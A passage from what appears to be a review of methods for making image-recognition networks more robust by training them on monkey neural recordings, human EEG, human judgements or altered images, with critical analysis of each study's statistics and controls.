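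One possible reason is that the recordings covered too little. Another is that the training mostly taught the network to separate those eight categories more cleanly, which would make its answers harder to change but wouldn't make its vision more like a primate's. Cleaner separation could raise CKA scores, because CKA gives most weight to the few directions along which responses vary most.

Suppose, for illustration, that half of the variance in the IT responses comes from differences between the eight categories. The average responses to eight categories can differ along at most seven independent directions, and this half fills them evenly. The other half, which distinguishes images within a category, fills 93 further directions evenly. A network layer that represented only the category of each image, with no category favoured, would then have a CKA with IT cortex of

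$$\sqrt{\frac{7\,(0.5/7)^2}{7\,(0.5/7)^2 + 93\,(0.5/93)^2}} = 0.96,$$

although it would miss half of the variance. The real proportions may be quite different, but the example shows how a high score can come from information that the category labels already contain. To find out how much the recordings add, one has to compare these networks with others that learned the same eight categories from labels alone.

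A second attempt at IT training had similar results. Djambazovska's master's thesis, *Bridging Artificial and Primate Vision* (2023), used large sets of electrode recordings to train a network on object recognition and IT responses together. The network became more similar to IT cortex in new recording sessions and held-out animals, and more robust to image distortions and adversarial attacks. The replication is not entirely independent, because Kohitij Kar, joint first author of the earlier study, co-supervised two of the thesis's projects.

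The thesis also shows that the match with IT cortex depends on how images are presented. Networks matched the recordings best when the image spanned 7 to 11 degrees of visual angle. The match improved when Djambazovska removed the background and worsened when she put the object in a scene where it didn't belong. A network trained to match IT responses to objects without their usual surroundings may therefore learn a representation that applies less well to ordinary photographs.

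### Training on human EEG

Electrodes implanted in monkeys are expensive and limit how many images an experiment can use. Electroencephalography (EEG) instead measures electrical activity through the scalp. It can follow the brain's response over time in ordinary volunteers, but each electrode picks up a mixture of signals from many areas.

Guo, Choksi and colleagues (2024), in *Limited but consistent gains in adversarial robustness by co-training object recognition models*, used EEG from ten people who had each viewed 16,540 colour photographs from the THINGS collection four times. The photographs showed 1,654 kinds of object, with ten photographs of each. Much of the earlier work, including some with human fMRI, had used small greyscale images. The researchers averaged the four responses to each photograph and kept the signals from 17 electrodes over the back of the head, at 100 time points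 from 0.2 seconds before the image appeared to 0.8 seconds after.

A ResNet-50 that had already trained on ImageNet learned to classify the photographs and predict the EEG at the same time. The loss contained two further numbers, $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$, which set the balance between the tasks and which training adjusted along with the weights:

$$L = \frac{L_{\text{EEG}}}{2\delta_1^2} + \frac{L_{\text{task}}}{2\delta_2^2} + \log\delta_1 + \log\delta_2.$$

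For a fixed value of $L_{\text{EEG}}$, the total is lowest when $\delta_1^2 = L_{\text{EEG}}$, which gives the EEG term a weight of $1/(2L_{\text{EEG}})$. A task with a large remaining error therefore gets a smaller weight. Much of any EEG signal is noise that no network can predict, so this rule may have kept the influence of the brain data small.

The researchers tried 24 designs for the part of the network that predicts EEG. They trained each design separately on each person's data from three random starting points, which gave 720 networks. They then attacked each network on one held-out photograph per category and compared its accuracy with that of a ResNet-50 trained only to classify. The table gives the gain over the ResNet-50 in percentage points, averaged over people, starting points and a range of attack budgets.

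| Attack | Average design | Best design |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, $\ell_2$ norm | 4.2 | 8.0 |
| PGD, $\ell_\infty$ norm | 2.3 | 4.4 |
| Carlini–Wagner, $\ell_2$ norm | 4.2 | 7.6 |

The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the smallest image change that causes an error, rather than setting a fixed limit on its size. All 24 designs became more robust under all three attacks, so the effect is consistent, as described in the paper's title.

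The attacks were stronger than the single-step tests in some earlier work but still fairly mild. Most of the $\ell_\infty$ budgets in the average were below 0.3/255. The largest $\ell_2$ budget for PGD was 1.0, which would change each of the 150,528 values of a standard colour image by about 0.66/255 if spread evenly. Guo, Choksi and colleagues call this budget high. The PGD steps added up to only 1.25 to 1.33 times the budget, so the attacks could reach the edge of the allowed range but not search widely along it. Longer attacks might have reduced the gains.

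Designs that predicted the EEG better also tended to be more robust. The study reports correlations of 0.53 to 0.61 for this relation, but these values appear to be shares of variance explained. For the $\ell_2$ version of PGD, the published averages of the 24 designs correlate at 0.78, which is 0.61 when squared. The sample size for this figure is therefore 24 designs, not 720 independent networks.

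All 24 networks predicted the EEG about equally well, with correlations between 0.26 and 0.31 in the most informative period. They differed more in where the EEG branch took its input. The most robust design combined input from the last two of the ResNet's four blocks, which may have allowed the EEG task to change more of the network. That could have improved both EEG prediction and robustness, without either causing the other.

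Shuffled and random EEG provide a more direct test of this, and training with either also made the network more robust. Real EEG gave the largest gain, but the published comparison uses the one design of the 24 that had done best with real EEG. This choice favours real EEG, because the best of many results is partly due to luck. Guo, Choksi and colleagues accept that simple statistics of the signal account for some of the benefit and ask which ones.

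Robustness was most closely related to how well the networks predicted EEG signals from 90 to 140 milliseconds after the image appeared. The networks predicted electrodes over the early visual areas best, but robustness was more closely related to how well they predicted electrodes slightly further forward. The researchers infer that later stages of visual processing contribute more. This agrees with the case for IT cortex, but an electrode's position on the scalp doesn't reliably show which area produced its signal. The researchers also chose the length of the time window partly because it gave the highest correlation.

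Lu, Wang and Golomb trained CORnet-S on the same EEG data, mainly to better predict fMRI responses and human behaviour. Guo, Choksi and colleagues point out that this work tested only one attack, the weak fast gradient sign method.

### Matching V1, V4 and IT together

If several stages of the visual system contribute to robustness, a network might gain more from matching all of them. Jain and colleagues tested this with the same CORnet-Z network and CIFAR-100 images as in their V1 experiment. They used the responses of 166 V1 neurons to 7,250 images, and of 88 sites in V4 and 168 in IT cortex to 3,200 images. They used each area's recordings to train the corresponding block of the network.

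Deep CCA, InfoNCE and VICReg were each tried as the alignment loss. All three use small networks to reduce the model's responses and the brain's responses to ten numbers each per image.

InfoNCE turns the match into a recognition task: given the network's ten numbers for an image, it rewards similarity to the brain's numbers for the same image and penalises similarity to those for other images in the batch. VICReg adds three penalties. If $Z$ holds the numbers from the network and $Z'$ those from the brain, the loss with the weights that Jain and colleagues used is

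$$L_{\text{VICReg}} = 2\,s(Z,Z') + 2\,[v(Z)+v(Z')] + [c(Z)+c(Z')].$$

Here $s$ is the average squared distance between the two descriptions of the same image. The term $v$ grows when one of the ten numbers varies too little from image to image, and $c$ grows when different numbers carry overlapping information.

In each of the ten repetitions, the network had the same starting weights and image order as an ordinary CORnet-Z. Jain and colleagues chose the weight of the neural terms by accuracy on clean images, so they did not tune it to the corruption test. The table shows the number of corruptions, out of 19, on which the network did significantly better when it matched all three areas, and the number on which it did significantly worse with shuffled recordings than with real ones.

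| Alignment loss | Improved over ordinary network | Worse when shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| VICReg | 4: contrast, fog, frost, saturation | 9 |
| InfoNCE | 1: contrast | 0 |
| Deep CCA | 0 | 19 |

The abstract credits InfoNCE with two corruptions, but the results section reports only one.

With 19 tests, one false positive is likely even if training on brain data has no effect. Jain and colleagues therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the $k$-th with $0.05k/19$. The fourth smallest must be below 0.0105, and frost and saturation passed with values of about 0.005. This corrects for the number of corruptions but not for trying three losses. In a single correction over all 57 tests, contrast and fog would still pass, while frost and saturation would be borderline.

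Significance here mostly reflects how consistent a gain was. With ten matched pairs of networks, the test statistic is the average gain divided by $s_d/\sqrt{10}$, where $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the gains. For saturation the statistic was 3.70, so the average gain was 1.2 times the standard deviation. A gain of a fraction of a point could produce that value if nearly every pair had it.

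The study's tests don't establish its claim that VICReg is superior to the other two losses. Jain and colleagues compared each loss with the ordinary network but never with another loss. On fog, for example, VICReg may pass the threshold and InfoNCE just miss it even though the two hardly differ.

Matching more areas did not clearly help either. When Jain and colleagues used Deep CCA to match one area at a time, only IT recordings produced significant gains, on JPEG compression and pixelation. Both gains disappeared when they added V1 and V4. This gives some support to the idea that IT cortex is a better target than V1, but no support for matching all three areas with Deep CCA.

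With VICReg, networks trained with real recordings handled contrast, fog and frost better than those trained with shuffled recordings or none, so the advantage over shuffled recordings cannot come entirely from harm done by shuffling. Brain-inspired methods do not usually help with these corruptions. VOneNet lost accuracy on fog and low contrast, and Safarani and colleagues' V1 training brought no overall gain on weather effects. The benefit with VICReg may therefore come from something other than the reduced sensitivity to fine detail that could explain many of the earlier results.

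However, only the first of its three terms uses the pairing between images and brain responses. The other two also push the network towards varied, non-overlapping features, even after shuffling, so they could account for part of the gain over the ordinary network. Training with only those two terms, applied to the network's own activity, would measure that part.

Jain and colleagues also did not establish that similarity produced their results. They used all their recordings for training and kept none to test whether the networks had become more brain-like. Much of the alignment could have happened in the small networks between CORnet-Z and the loss, leaving the classifier's own features little changed. Dapello and colleagues measured similarity on new animals, so their study remains the better test of the link between similarity and robustness.

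### Why the gains are small

EEG training seems to improve robustness much less than adversarial training does. In Gavrikov and Keuper's comparison of ResNet-50s, a tiny amount of adversarial training raised accuracy under PGD at 0.5/255 by 28 points. The best EEG network gained 4.4 points under $\ell_\infty$ attacks, most of them weaker than 0.5/255. The two studies used different images and averaged their results differently, but these differences are unlikely to explain so large a gap. Nothing suggests that EEG training comes close to adversarial training at the usual budget of 4/255.

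For common corruptions, the obvious alternative to using brain data is training on altered images. Jain and colleagues argue that brain data are the better solution because training on one corruption often doesn't help with others. Their own results only weakly support this, since even their best method produced no reliable change on 15 of the 19 corruptions.

Most of these researchers blame a shortage of neural data. Dapello and colleagues and Jain and colleagues both call for larger neural datasets. Jain and colleagues had V4 and IT responses to 3,200 images, compared with 50,000 labelled images in CIFAR-100. The failure to generalise beyond eight categories fits this explanation. So does Safarani and colleagues' finding that predicted V1 responses, which were available for every training image, helped more than recorded ones. Jain and colleagues suggest generating synthetic IT responses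 in the same way.

The EEG study counts against the simplest version of this explanation, because its recordings covered every category in the test and the gains were still modest. But EEG is noisy, and a network may learn less from many poor recordings than from a few good ones. A fairer test would keep the recording method the same and vary the number of images and categories. Collecting more data would make sense if robustness kept rising as the dataset grew.

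A weak starting network can inflate a gain in robustness or hide one. CORnet-Z reaches only about 45% accuracy on clean CIFAR-100 images, and almost any additional constraint may help a network that poor. Jain and colleagues attribute their failure to find a benefit from Deep CCA partly to the network's limited features, and note that Dapello and colleagues started from a deeper network with ImageNet training. Weak networks cannot fully explain the small effects, though, because the EEG study used a pretrained ResNet-50.

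The method also has a limitation that more recordings of the same kind would be slow to overcome. In the attacks by Guo, Lee and colleagues, sites in IT cortex were roughly ten times less sensitive than units in an ordinary ResNet-50. A network that copied this property would be much more robust than any network in these studies seems to be. But the alignment loss depends only on the network's responses to the images that the animal or person saw, while adversarial robustness depends on how much a tiny perturbation of each image can change those responses. The recorded images differ from one another by far more than such a perturbation, so a network can match the brain on all of them and still respond very differently to a slightly perturbed copy, in any of 150,528 pixel dimensions.

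Any robustness the network gains must therefore come from how training happens to shape its responses between the recorded images. Shuffled and random targets can also make a network's responses smoother, which could be why they sometimes help too. Recording the brain's responses to adversarially perturbed images and training a network to reproduce them would supply the missing information directly, and would be close to adversarial training with brain responses in place of the labels.

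## Networks trained on human judgements or human-like visual experience

Human judgements are cheaper to collect than brain recordings. Volunteers have marked the important regions of nearly 200,000 ImageNet photographs, compared with the 3,200 images in Jain and colleagues' IT recordings. Other methods alter the training images, without using human data, so that a network has to rely on the cues people use, or so that the images resemble what an infant sees. Altered images also add variety to the training data, which can make a network more robust whether or not it behaves more like a person.

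### Training on style-altered images

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tried to give networks the human preference for shape by making texture useless during training. Their dataset, Stylized-ImageNet, contains every ImageNet photograph repainted in the style of a randomly chosen painting. A lemur's outline mostly survives, but its fur is replaced by brush strokes that could appear on any other object, and the network must still label the image as a lemur.

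To check that local texture was no longer enough to identify the correct label, they trained networks that process the image only in small patches. With patches 9 pixels wide, the correct label was among the network's top five predictions for 70.0% of ordinary pictures but only 10.0% of repainted ones. A full ResNet-50 reached 79.0% on the repainted pictures, so it must have combined information over larger distances.

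Training on the repainted images raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 0.22 to 0.81. Although the network had never seen any of the distortions from the 2018 laboratory experiments, it did better than an ordinary ResNet-50 on nearly all of them, with the exception of blur, and often came close to human accuracy. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that recognising objects by shape makes a network robust, because noise, rain and snow damage texture more than outlines.

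Their results on ImageNet-C fit this explanation less well. The table shows four ResNet-50s that differ only in training.

| Training images | Clean accuracy | Mean corruption error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 76.1% | 76.7 |
| Repainted | 60.2% | 77.3 |
| Both | 74.6% | 69.3 |
| Both, then natural only | 76.7% | 73.8 |

The network with a shape bias of 0.81 was trained only on repainted images, and its corruption error is slightly worse than the ordinary network's. It handled noise better but did much worse on defocus blur, brightness changes and JPEG compression. Its low accuracy on clean images raises its corruption error, so shape bias may still have helped. But the large improvement in corruption error, from 76.7 to 69.3, came from a network trained on both ordinary and repainted images, with a training set twice as large.

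### Separating shape bias from variety of style

Repainting makes texture uninformative, but it also exposes the network to a much wider range of appearances, and either change could improve robustness. In *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) separated the two by training on edge maps, which are black-and-white line drawings made automatically from photographs. Edge maps keep an object's shape and remove its texture without adding any variety of style.

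They also repainted the edge maps in the styles of paintings. For another version, they blended the repainted maps equally with the original photographs. For each kind of image, they trained a ResNet-18 on 20 ImageNet classes, first on the altered images and then with natural photographs added. All the networks reached about 87% accuracy on clean images, so clean accuracy cannot explain the differences between them.

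The table shows how many of 100 cue-conflict images each network classified by shape and how many by texture. The shape bias is calculated from these counts. The last column shows average accuracy on the 15 common corruptions.

| Training images | Shape choices | Texture choices | Shape bias | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural photographs | 11 | 39 | 0.22 | 64.7% |
| Repainted photographs | 34 | 2 | 0.94 | 77.6% |
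| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 0.75 | 62.0% |
| Repainted edge maps | 55 | 6 | 0.90 | 71.8% |
| Edge maps, then repainted photographs | 62 | 5 | 0.93 | 71.6% |
| Repainted edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 0.63 | 79.0% |

The network trained on edge maps chose shape four times as often as the ordinary network but was slightly less accurate on corrupted images. Training on repainted versions of the same edge maps raised that accuracy by about 10 points. The network trained on blended images was the most robust, even though it was less shape-biased than the one trained on repainted photographs. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that varied styles make networks robust and that shape bias is a by-product. They found the same pattern with ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and MobileNetV2. With 200 classes, the network with the stronger shape bias was again not the more robust one.

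Part of their argument depends on how they measure shape bias. They rank networks mainly by the number of shape choices, which puts edge maps ahead of repainted photographs. The usual ratio reverses that order. Across the six networks, the correlation between shape bias and accuracy on corrupted images is −0.04 for the number of shape choices and 0.41 for the ratio, although six networks are too few to distinguish either value from zero. On both measures, edge maps increase shape bias without improving robustness, and the blended images produce a more robust network with less shape bias.

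Another weakness is that edge maps look very different from photographs, so training on them might make a network less robust in one way while shape bias makes it more robust in another. Mummadi and colleagues gave edge maps only a hundredth of the weight of natural photographs in the second stage of training, because a higher weight lowered clean accuracy. Their experiment therefore shows that shape bias is not enough to make a network robust, but it doesn't rule out that shape bias gives some benefit in a network trained on more natural images.

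A further experiment suggests why one kind of training can change both properties. The researchers took a network trained on natural photographs, froze its filters and adjusted only the scale and shift that its normalisation layers apply to each channel. Adjusting these on blurred images raised accuracy on Gaussian blur from 43.0% to 77.3%, and adjusting them on repainted images raised the number of shape choices from 63 to 130 out of 400. An ordinary network therefore already has features that respond to shape and features that survive blur, but gives them little weight. The blur result is not evidence of robustness to unfamiliar corruptions, because the network was tuned on the same blur it was tested on.

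### Whether ordinary networks rely on texture

Two later studies question whether ordinary networks prefer texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) disrupted one kind of information at a time instead of setting shape against texture. They cut images into a 3×3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt overall shape, or used a 6×6 grid to disrupt local shape as well. To reduce texture, they smoothed surfaces with a filter that mostly preserves edges. Twenty people and a range of networks classified the altered images. The table shows what share of their original accuracy they kept.

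| Observer | 3×3 shuffle | 6×6 shuffle | Texture reduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 96% | 76% | 95% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that the basic ResNet-50 relies mainly on local shape. The 6×6 shuffle is the better evidence for this, because it leaves texture almost intact and so should do little harm to a network that relies on texture. The 80% figure is less convincing because, by the researchers' own measurements, the filter leaves about half of the fine detail in place, and a network could still be using it. They also chose most of the images from those that a ResNet-50 had classified most confidently. When texture was reduced, people lost only 2% of their accuracy and the basic ResNet-50 lost 20%, so the network still seems to rely more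 on surface detail than people do.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that many cue-conflict images are hard to read. When 88 people tried to name the object that supplied the texture, their agreement (Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) was only 0.29, compared with 0.73 for shape. If the texture is often unrecognisable, the test cannot fairly measure anyone's preference for shape over texture.

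Their replacement uses separate images for shape and texture, with ten categories of each. The score for either cue is

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i},$$

where $r_i$ is the rank of the correct label among all the labels the network can give. A correct first guess counts as 1 and a correct second guess as 0.5. Texture preference is the texture score divided by the sum of both scores. On this measure, an ordinary ResNet-50 has a texture preference of 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images.

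Adversarially trained ResNet-50s had a significantly stronger shape preference than the baseline on cue-conflict images, but Kim and colleagues found no significant change with the images in their new test. If they are right, part of the correlation between shape bias and adversarial robustness comes from the cue-conflict images. That would weaken Hoak and colleagues' case for making networks more shape-biased.

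However, Kim and colleagues validated their test by checking its results against what they expected from each training method. They expected adversarial training not to change shape preference, so this result is not independent support. The value of 0.49 also depends on their choice of categories, because the shape and texture images show different objects, and a harder set of textures would have lowered it.

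Neither study measured robustness to corruptions or attacks, so neither changes Mummadi and colleagues' main result. But they do make the original explanation for why repainted images help less likely, because a network that never depended heavily on texture would benefit less from reducing that dependence. Burgert and colleagues also found that modern training made ResNet-50 much more similar to people, without changing its architecture or using human data. They suggest stronger regularisation, more varied training images and longer training as likely reasons.

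### Similarity judgements as training targets

People's judgements can also serve directly as a training target. One source is people's choices of the odd one out among three photographs. If $s_{ij}$ is the similarity of a network's responses to images $i$ and $j$, the probability that the network assigns to image $k$ as the odd one out is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{s_{ij}}+e^{s_{ik}}+e^{s_{jk}}}.$$

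Training raises the probability of the image the person picked. If the network's similarity is 2 between a cat and a dog, and 1 between each of them and a truck, the formula gives the truck a probability of 0.58. If the person picks the truck, training makes the network's responses to the cat and dog more alike and less like its response to the truck.

*Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 finding by Muttenthaler and colleagues that training objective and dataset matter more than architecture for matching human similarity judgements. This is a reason to change how networks are trained, but it also makes comparisons between existing models hard to interpret, because datasets and objectives affect robustness too.

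Training on human similarity judgements could plausibly help networks handle distribution shift, because information about how categories relate to one another may still be useful when a photograph looks unusual. Broad labels such as "animal" and "vehicle" also provide much of this information, so a fair baseline would be a network trained on those labels for equally long. Another control would be a network trained on shuffled human choices.

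There is less reason to expect adversarial robustness from training on these judgements because, like brain responses to ordinary photographs, they do not constrain how the network responds to tiny changes in an image.

### Harmonisation

Harmonisation trains a network to use the parts of an image that people use. The human data come from ClickMe, a project in which people marked the regions that helped them recognise an object, such as an animal's face or the wheels of a car. Linsley, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Alignment*, used these maps to train 14 networks with the loss

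$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda_1\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big\|\big[z(P_i(g))\big]^+ - \big[z(P_i(\phi))\big]^+\Big\|_2 + \lambda_2\sum_j\theta_j^2.$$

The map $g$ is computed from the network's gradient and shows how strongly each pixel affects the network's answer, while $\phi$ is the human map. The function $P_i$ blurs and shrinks a map to one of $N$ scales, and $z$ gives it a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The plus sign sets negative values to zero, so only regions of above-average importance count. The last term keeps the weights small. Images without a ClickMe map contribute only to the classification loss.

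Linsley and colleagues then attacked 283 networks on 1,000 images. For each image, they looked for the smallest $\ell_2$ perturbation that changed the network's answer, and they called its average size the network's perturbation tolerance. They also measured how closely the perturbation matched the regions people had marked, using the rank correlation between the two maps, which they call adversarial alignment. If people had marked a monkey's face, a perturbation concentrated there would score high, and one spread over the background would score low.

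More accurate networks tolerated larger perturbations, with a rank correlation of 0.70 between ImageNet accuracy and tolerance. But their perturbations matched the human maps less well, with a correlation of −0.53 between accuracy and alignment. For example, adversarial alignment was −0.15 for the most accurate network, a version of EVA with 89.6% accuracy, and 0.38 for MixNet-L, which had 79.0% accuracy.

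An $\ell_2$ distance grows with image size, and EVA uses images 336 pixels wide instead of the usual 224. The same average change per pixel therefore produces a distance 1.5 times as large for EVA. Image size doesn't fully account for the relation between accuracy and tolerance, because Linsley and colleagues found a similar correlation, 0.72, with $\ell_\infty$ attacks.

Harmonised networks were an exception to this trade-off. Attacks on them matched the human maps better than attacks on any other network did, and the networks also had fairly high tolerance. A harmonised ResNet-50 was 14% more accurate on ImageNet than an adversarially trained one, though its tolerance was lower (14.69 compared with 23.95). *Beyond Adversarial Robustness*, a later workshop paper by Feng, Linsley and colleagues from the same team, reports that both methods improve tolerance and alignment, but only harmonisation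 preserves ImageNet accuracy.

The alignment result follows partly from the method. Harmonisation trains the network's gradient to resemble the human map, and PGD uses a closely related gradient to construct the perturbation. The perturbation will therefore tend to fall on the marked regions even if harmonisation has not made the network much more robust. An attack without gradients, such as Square Attack, would be a more independent test of where the network is vulnerable.

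The tolerance result has a related problem. If training shapes the gradient to match a human map, the gradient may no longer point towards the most damaging perturbation, which is a form of gradient masking. The attack used only three steps of PGD per perturbation size, so it could do little to correct a poor starting direction. Its perturbations always changed the network's answer, but smaller ones may exist, so the tolerance figures are upper limits. A stronger attack could lower some networks' figures more than others'. The reported figures also exceed the search's stated maximum perturbation of 10, so they are probably in different units and cannot be compared directly with the $\ell_2$ budgets in other studies.

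Linsley and colleagues trained control versions of four architectures without the ClickMe term, so the effect of harmonisation can be separated from that of the rest of the training procedure. A stricter control would replace the human maps with maps from other images, or with a simple map that marks the centre. ClickMe maps mostly highlight the object, which is often near the middle, so a network might gain as much from learning to ignore the edges of the picture as from the human maps.

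The accuracy advantage over adversarial training also depends on how strong that training is. Linsley and colleagues used $\ell_\infty$ training budgets from about 0.26/255 to 25.5/255. The largest is far above the 4/255 usually used for ImageNet. With a very small budget, Gavrikov and Keuper's ResNet-50 lost almost no clean accuracy. Showing that human maps add something requires comparing harmonised and adversarially trained networks at equal accuracy.

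Linsley and colleagues argue that an attack on regions people rely on is less dangerous because it is more likely to affect people too, and so be noticed. This may be true when a person checks the image, but it would not protect a system that acts on its own. High alignment also does not mean that an attack needs a large perturbation, so the study measures tolerance separately.

### Blurred and infant-like training images

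Infants at first have low acuity, weak sensitivity to contrast and limited colour vision, all of which improve as they grow. Some researchers suspect that this sequence helps the visual system learn coarse structure before fine detail. Lu and colleagues (2025) imitated this development by changing acuity, contrast and colour during a network's training. Jang and Tong (2024) used the simpler method of training on blurred images.

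Wolff and colleagues report that the developmental method achieved competitive shape bias on the model-vs-human test. The blur-trained networks had slightly higher error consistency with people than ordinary networks did, but it stayed well below 0.2, compared with 0.43 between two people. Blurring images only at test time made behaviour more human-like than training on blurred images did.

Neither shape bias nor the average ImageNet-C score establishes robustness. Mummadi and colleagues' edge maps increased shape bias without making networks more accurate on corrupted images, and training on blurred images could do the same. Blurred training images could also raise the average ImageNet-C score simply because four of the benchmark's 15 corruptions are kinds of blur, so the network would have trained on images similar to part of the test. Researchers should therefore report results for noise,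 weather and digital corruptions separately from results for blur.

Testing the developmental explanation requires another control, a second network trained on the same blurred, low-contrast and weakly coloured images in random order. If this network becomes equally robust, the benefit comes from the variety of images. If the network trained in the infant-like order is more robust, that is evidence that the order matters.

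### Changing only the training objective

A network can also become more human-like without human data or a special set of images. Chang Ortega and colleagues kept architecture and training data fixed and varied the balance between two goals. Discriminative training teaches a network to give the correct label $y$ for an image $x$, and generative training teaches it which images are likely. The sum of the two is the log-probability of an image and its label together:

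$$\log p(x,y) = \log p(y\mid x) + \log p(x).$$

A coefficient $\alpha$ set the weight of the generative goal, from 0 for purely discriminative training to 1 for purely generative. The researchers compared 11 values of $\alpha$ on six tests, including shape bias, error consistency with people on distorted images, and agreement with ClickMe maps. On every test, the most human-like network had an intermediate $\alpha$, often around 0.5.

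The poor results at $\alpha=1$ are unsurprising for tests that require naming objects, because the generative goal uses no labels. The comparison with $\alpha=0$ suggests that adding a generative goal can make behaviour more human-like when the architecture and training images stay the same. However, the ImageNet versions used compressed descriptions from a separately trained network instead of pixels, and this compression may have removed some fine detail for every value of $\alpha$.

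The mixed networks also kept strong accuracy under distribution shift, according to Chang Ortega and colleagues. But error consistency, one part of the human-like behaviour, depends partly on accuracy, so it may have changed because the networks became more or less accurate. The researchers could also increase the number of shape choices after training, without changing the network's weights, by nudging each test image towards images to which the network assigned a higher probability.

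## Whether training for robustness makes networks more brain-like

Several studies report that adversarial training, which uses no brain recordings, makes networks resemble the visual system more closely. The researchers reverse the usual experiment by first making a network robust and then measuring its similarity to a brain or to human perception. If training for robustness increases similarity, it could explain some of the correlations between robustness and similarity across existing models.

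### Adversarial training and macaque V1

The clearest positive results come from V1. Kong, Margalit and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum*, compared networks with the responses of 166 V1 neurons in two macaques. The monkeys had viewed natural photographs and synthetic images with similar statistics. The comparison used three measures:

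- linear predictivity, corrected for noise;
- preferred spatial frequency, which the researchers found by showing the network small gratings and noting which one each unit responded to most;
- the eigenspectrum, which describes how a system's responses spread their variance over many independent directions.

To obtain the eigenspectrum, researchers find these directions (the principal components) and rank them by variance. In V1, the variance of the $n$-th component falls roughly as

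$$\lambda_n \propto n^{-\alpha}, \qquad \alpha \approx 1.$$

The hundredth component has a hundredth of the variance of the first when $\alpha = 1$, and a tenth when $\alpha = 0.5$. The later components mostly carry fine image detail, so fine detail strongly influences the responses when $\alpha$ is low. According to a theory by Stringer and colleagues, if $\alpha$ is below 1, a tiny change in the image can produce an unlimited change in the responses.

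Kong and colleagues first compared a ResNet-50 and a ResNet-18 with adversarially trained versions of the same networks. Both robust versions predicted V1 responses better, and their preferred spatial frequencies were closer to those of V1 cells. The similarity score for spatial frequency rose from 0.763 to 0.817 for ResNet-50 and from 0.771 to 0.790 for ResNet-18. The ResNet-18 gain is slight compared with the scores' standard deviation of nearly 0.04 across repeated simulations. The exponent $\alpha$ rose in both networks but stayed far below 1.

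The researchers then extended the comparison to 40 networks, 14 of them trained for robustness. Accuracy under attack had a correlation of 0.77 with V1 predictivity, 0.54 with the spatial-frequency score and only 0.36 with $\alpha$. The correlation with $\alpha$ also depended on the regression method they used to choose the most V1-like layer.

The matched pairs are better evidence than these correlations because both networks in each pair have the same architecture. They support the claim that adversarial training makes a network more V1-like. Kong and colleagues also suggest that building more V1-like models would improve robustness, but their experiment can't establish this because they varied robustness training and only measured similarity to V1.

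### V4, IT cortex and behaviour

Results for later visual areas are less consistent. In *Joint Rotational Invariance and Adversarial Training of a Dual-Stream Transformer*, Berrios and Deza (2022) trained four versions of a vision transformer that processes each image at two resolutions. They used adversarial training for one, rotated training images for another, both for the third and neither for the fourth, and submitted all four to Brain-Score.

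| Training | ImageNet accuracy | V1 | V2 | V4 | IT | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.1% | 0.473 | 0.274 | 0.478 | 0.484 | 0.500 |
| Adversarial | 64.6% | 0.497 | 0.343 | 0.508 | 0.519 | 0.441 |
| Rotated images | 79.2% | 0.458 | 0.288 | 0.495 | 0.503 | 0.547 |
| Both | 73.5% | 0.493 | 0.342 | 0.514 | 0.531 | 0.562 |

Adversarial training raised the score for every brain area, whether or not the training images included rotations. Without rotations, it lowered the behavioural score by 0.059, perhaps because the network lost 18 points of clean accuracy and no longer recognised objects that people find easy. With rotations, it raised the behavioural score slightly. Each condition had only one network, so small differences may be due to chance.

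By a different measure, training for robustness did not make networks more similar to V4 and IT cortex. In *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, Qian, Geisler and Wei compared only the part of a response that helps to tell two categories apart, such as cars and planes.

1. Find the weighted sum of a monkey's neural responses that best separates cars from planes. This gives every image a number, its decision variable, which shows how strongly the responses favour one category.
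2. Do the same for the network.
3. Correlate the two sets of numbers across the car images alone, then across the plane images alone.
4. Repeat this for every pair of categories and average the results.

Because the correlation stays within one category, two systems don't score highly just because both can tell cars from planes. They must also find the same cars easy or ambiguous. To correct for noise, the researchers split the neurons of each monkey and the units of each network into halves and decoded each half separately. If $r_{AB}$ is the correlation between systems $A$ and $B$, and $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the correlations between the halves of each system, the corrected value is

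$$\rho = \frac{r_{AB}}{\sqrt{r_A\,r_B}}.$$

For example, a raw correlation of 0.20 with reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.8 becomes 0.32.

The recordings covered 100 neurons in each of two macaques that had viewed 3,200 images of objects in eight categories. The monkeys correlated with each other at 0.57. Forty-three networks with ordinary ImageNet training correlated with the monkeys at 0.29 on average, and adversarially trained networks at 0.27. The adversarially trained networks correlated with one another at 0.69 on average. They had evidently converged on similar ways of separating the categories, which differed from the monkeys' way.

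These groups differed in architecture as well as training. The robust group included large modern networks such as Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L, whereas Kong and colleagues and Berrios and Deza compared versions of the same network. More accurate networks, which tend to be the modern designs, are less similar to the monkeys on this measure (a correlation of −0.70 among ordinary networks). Adversarial training could therefore have raised similarity within each architecture without raising the group average. Subtle differences would also be hard to detect with these scores, since even raw pixel values correlated with the two monkeys at 0.15 and 0.20.

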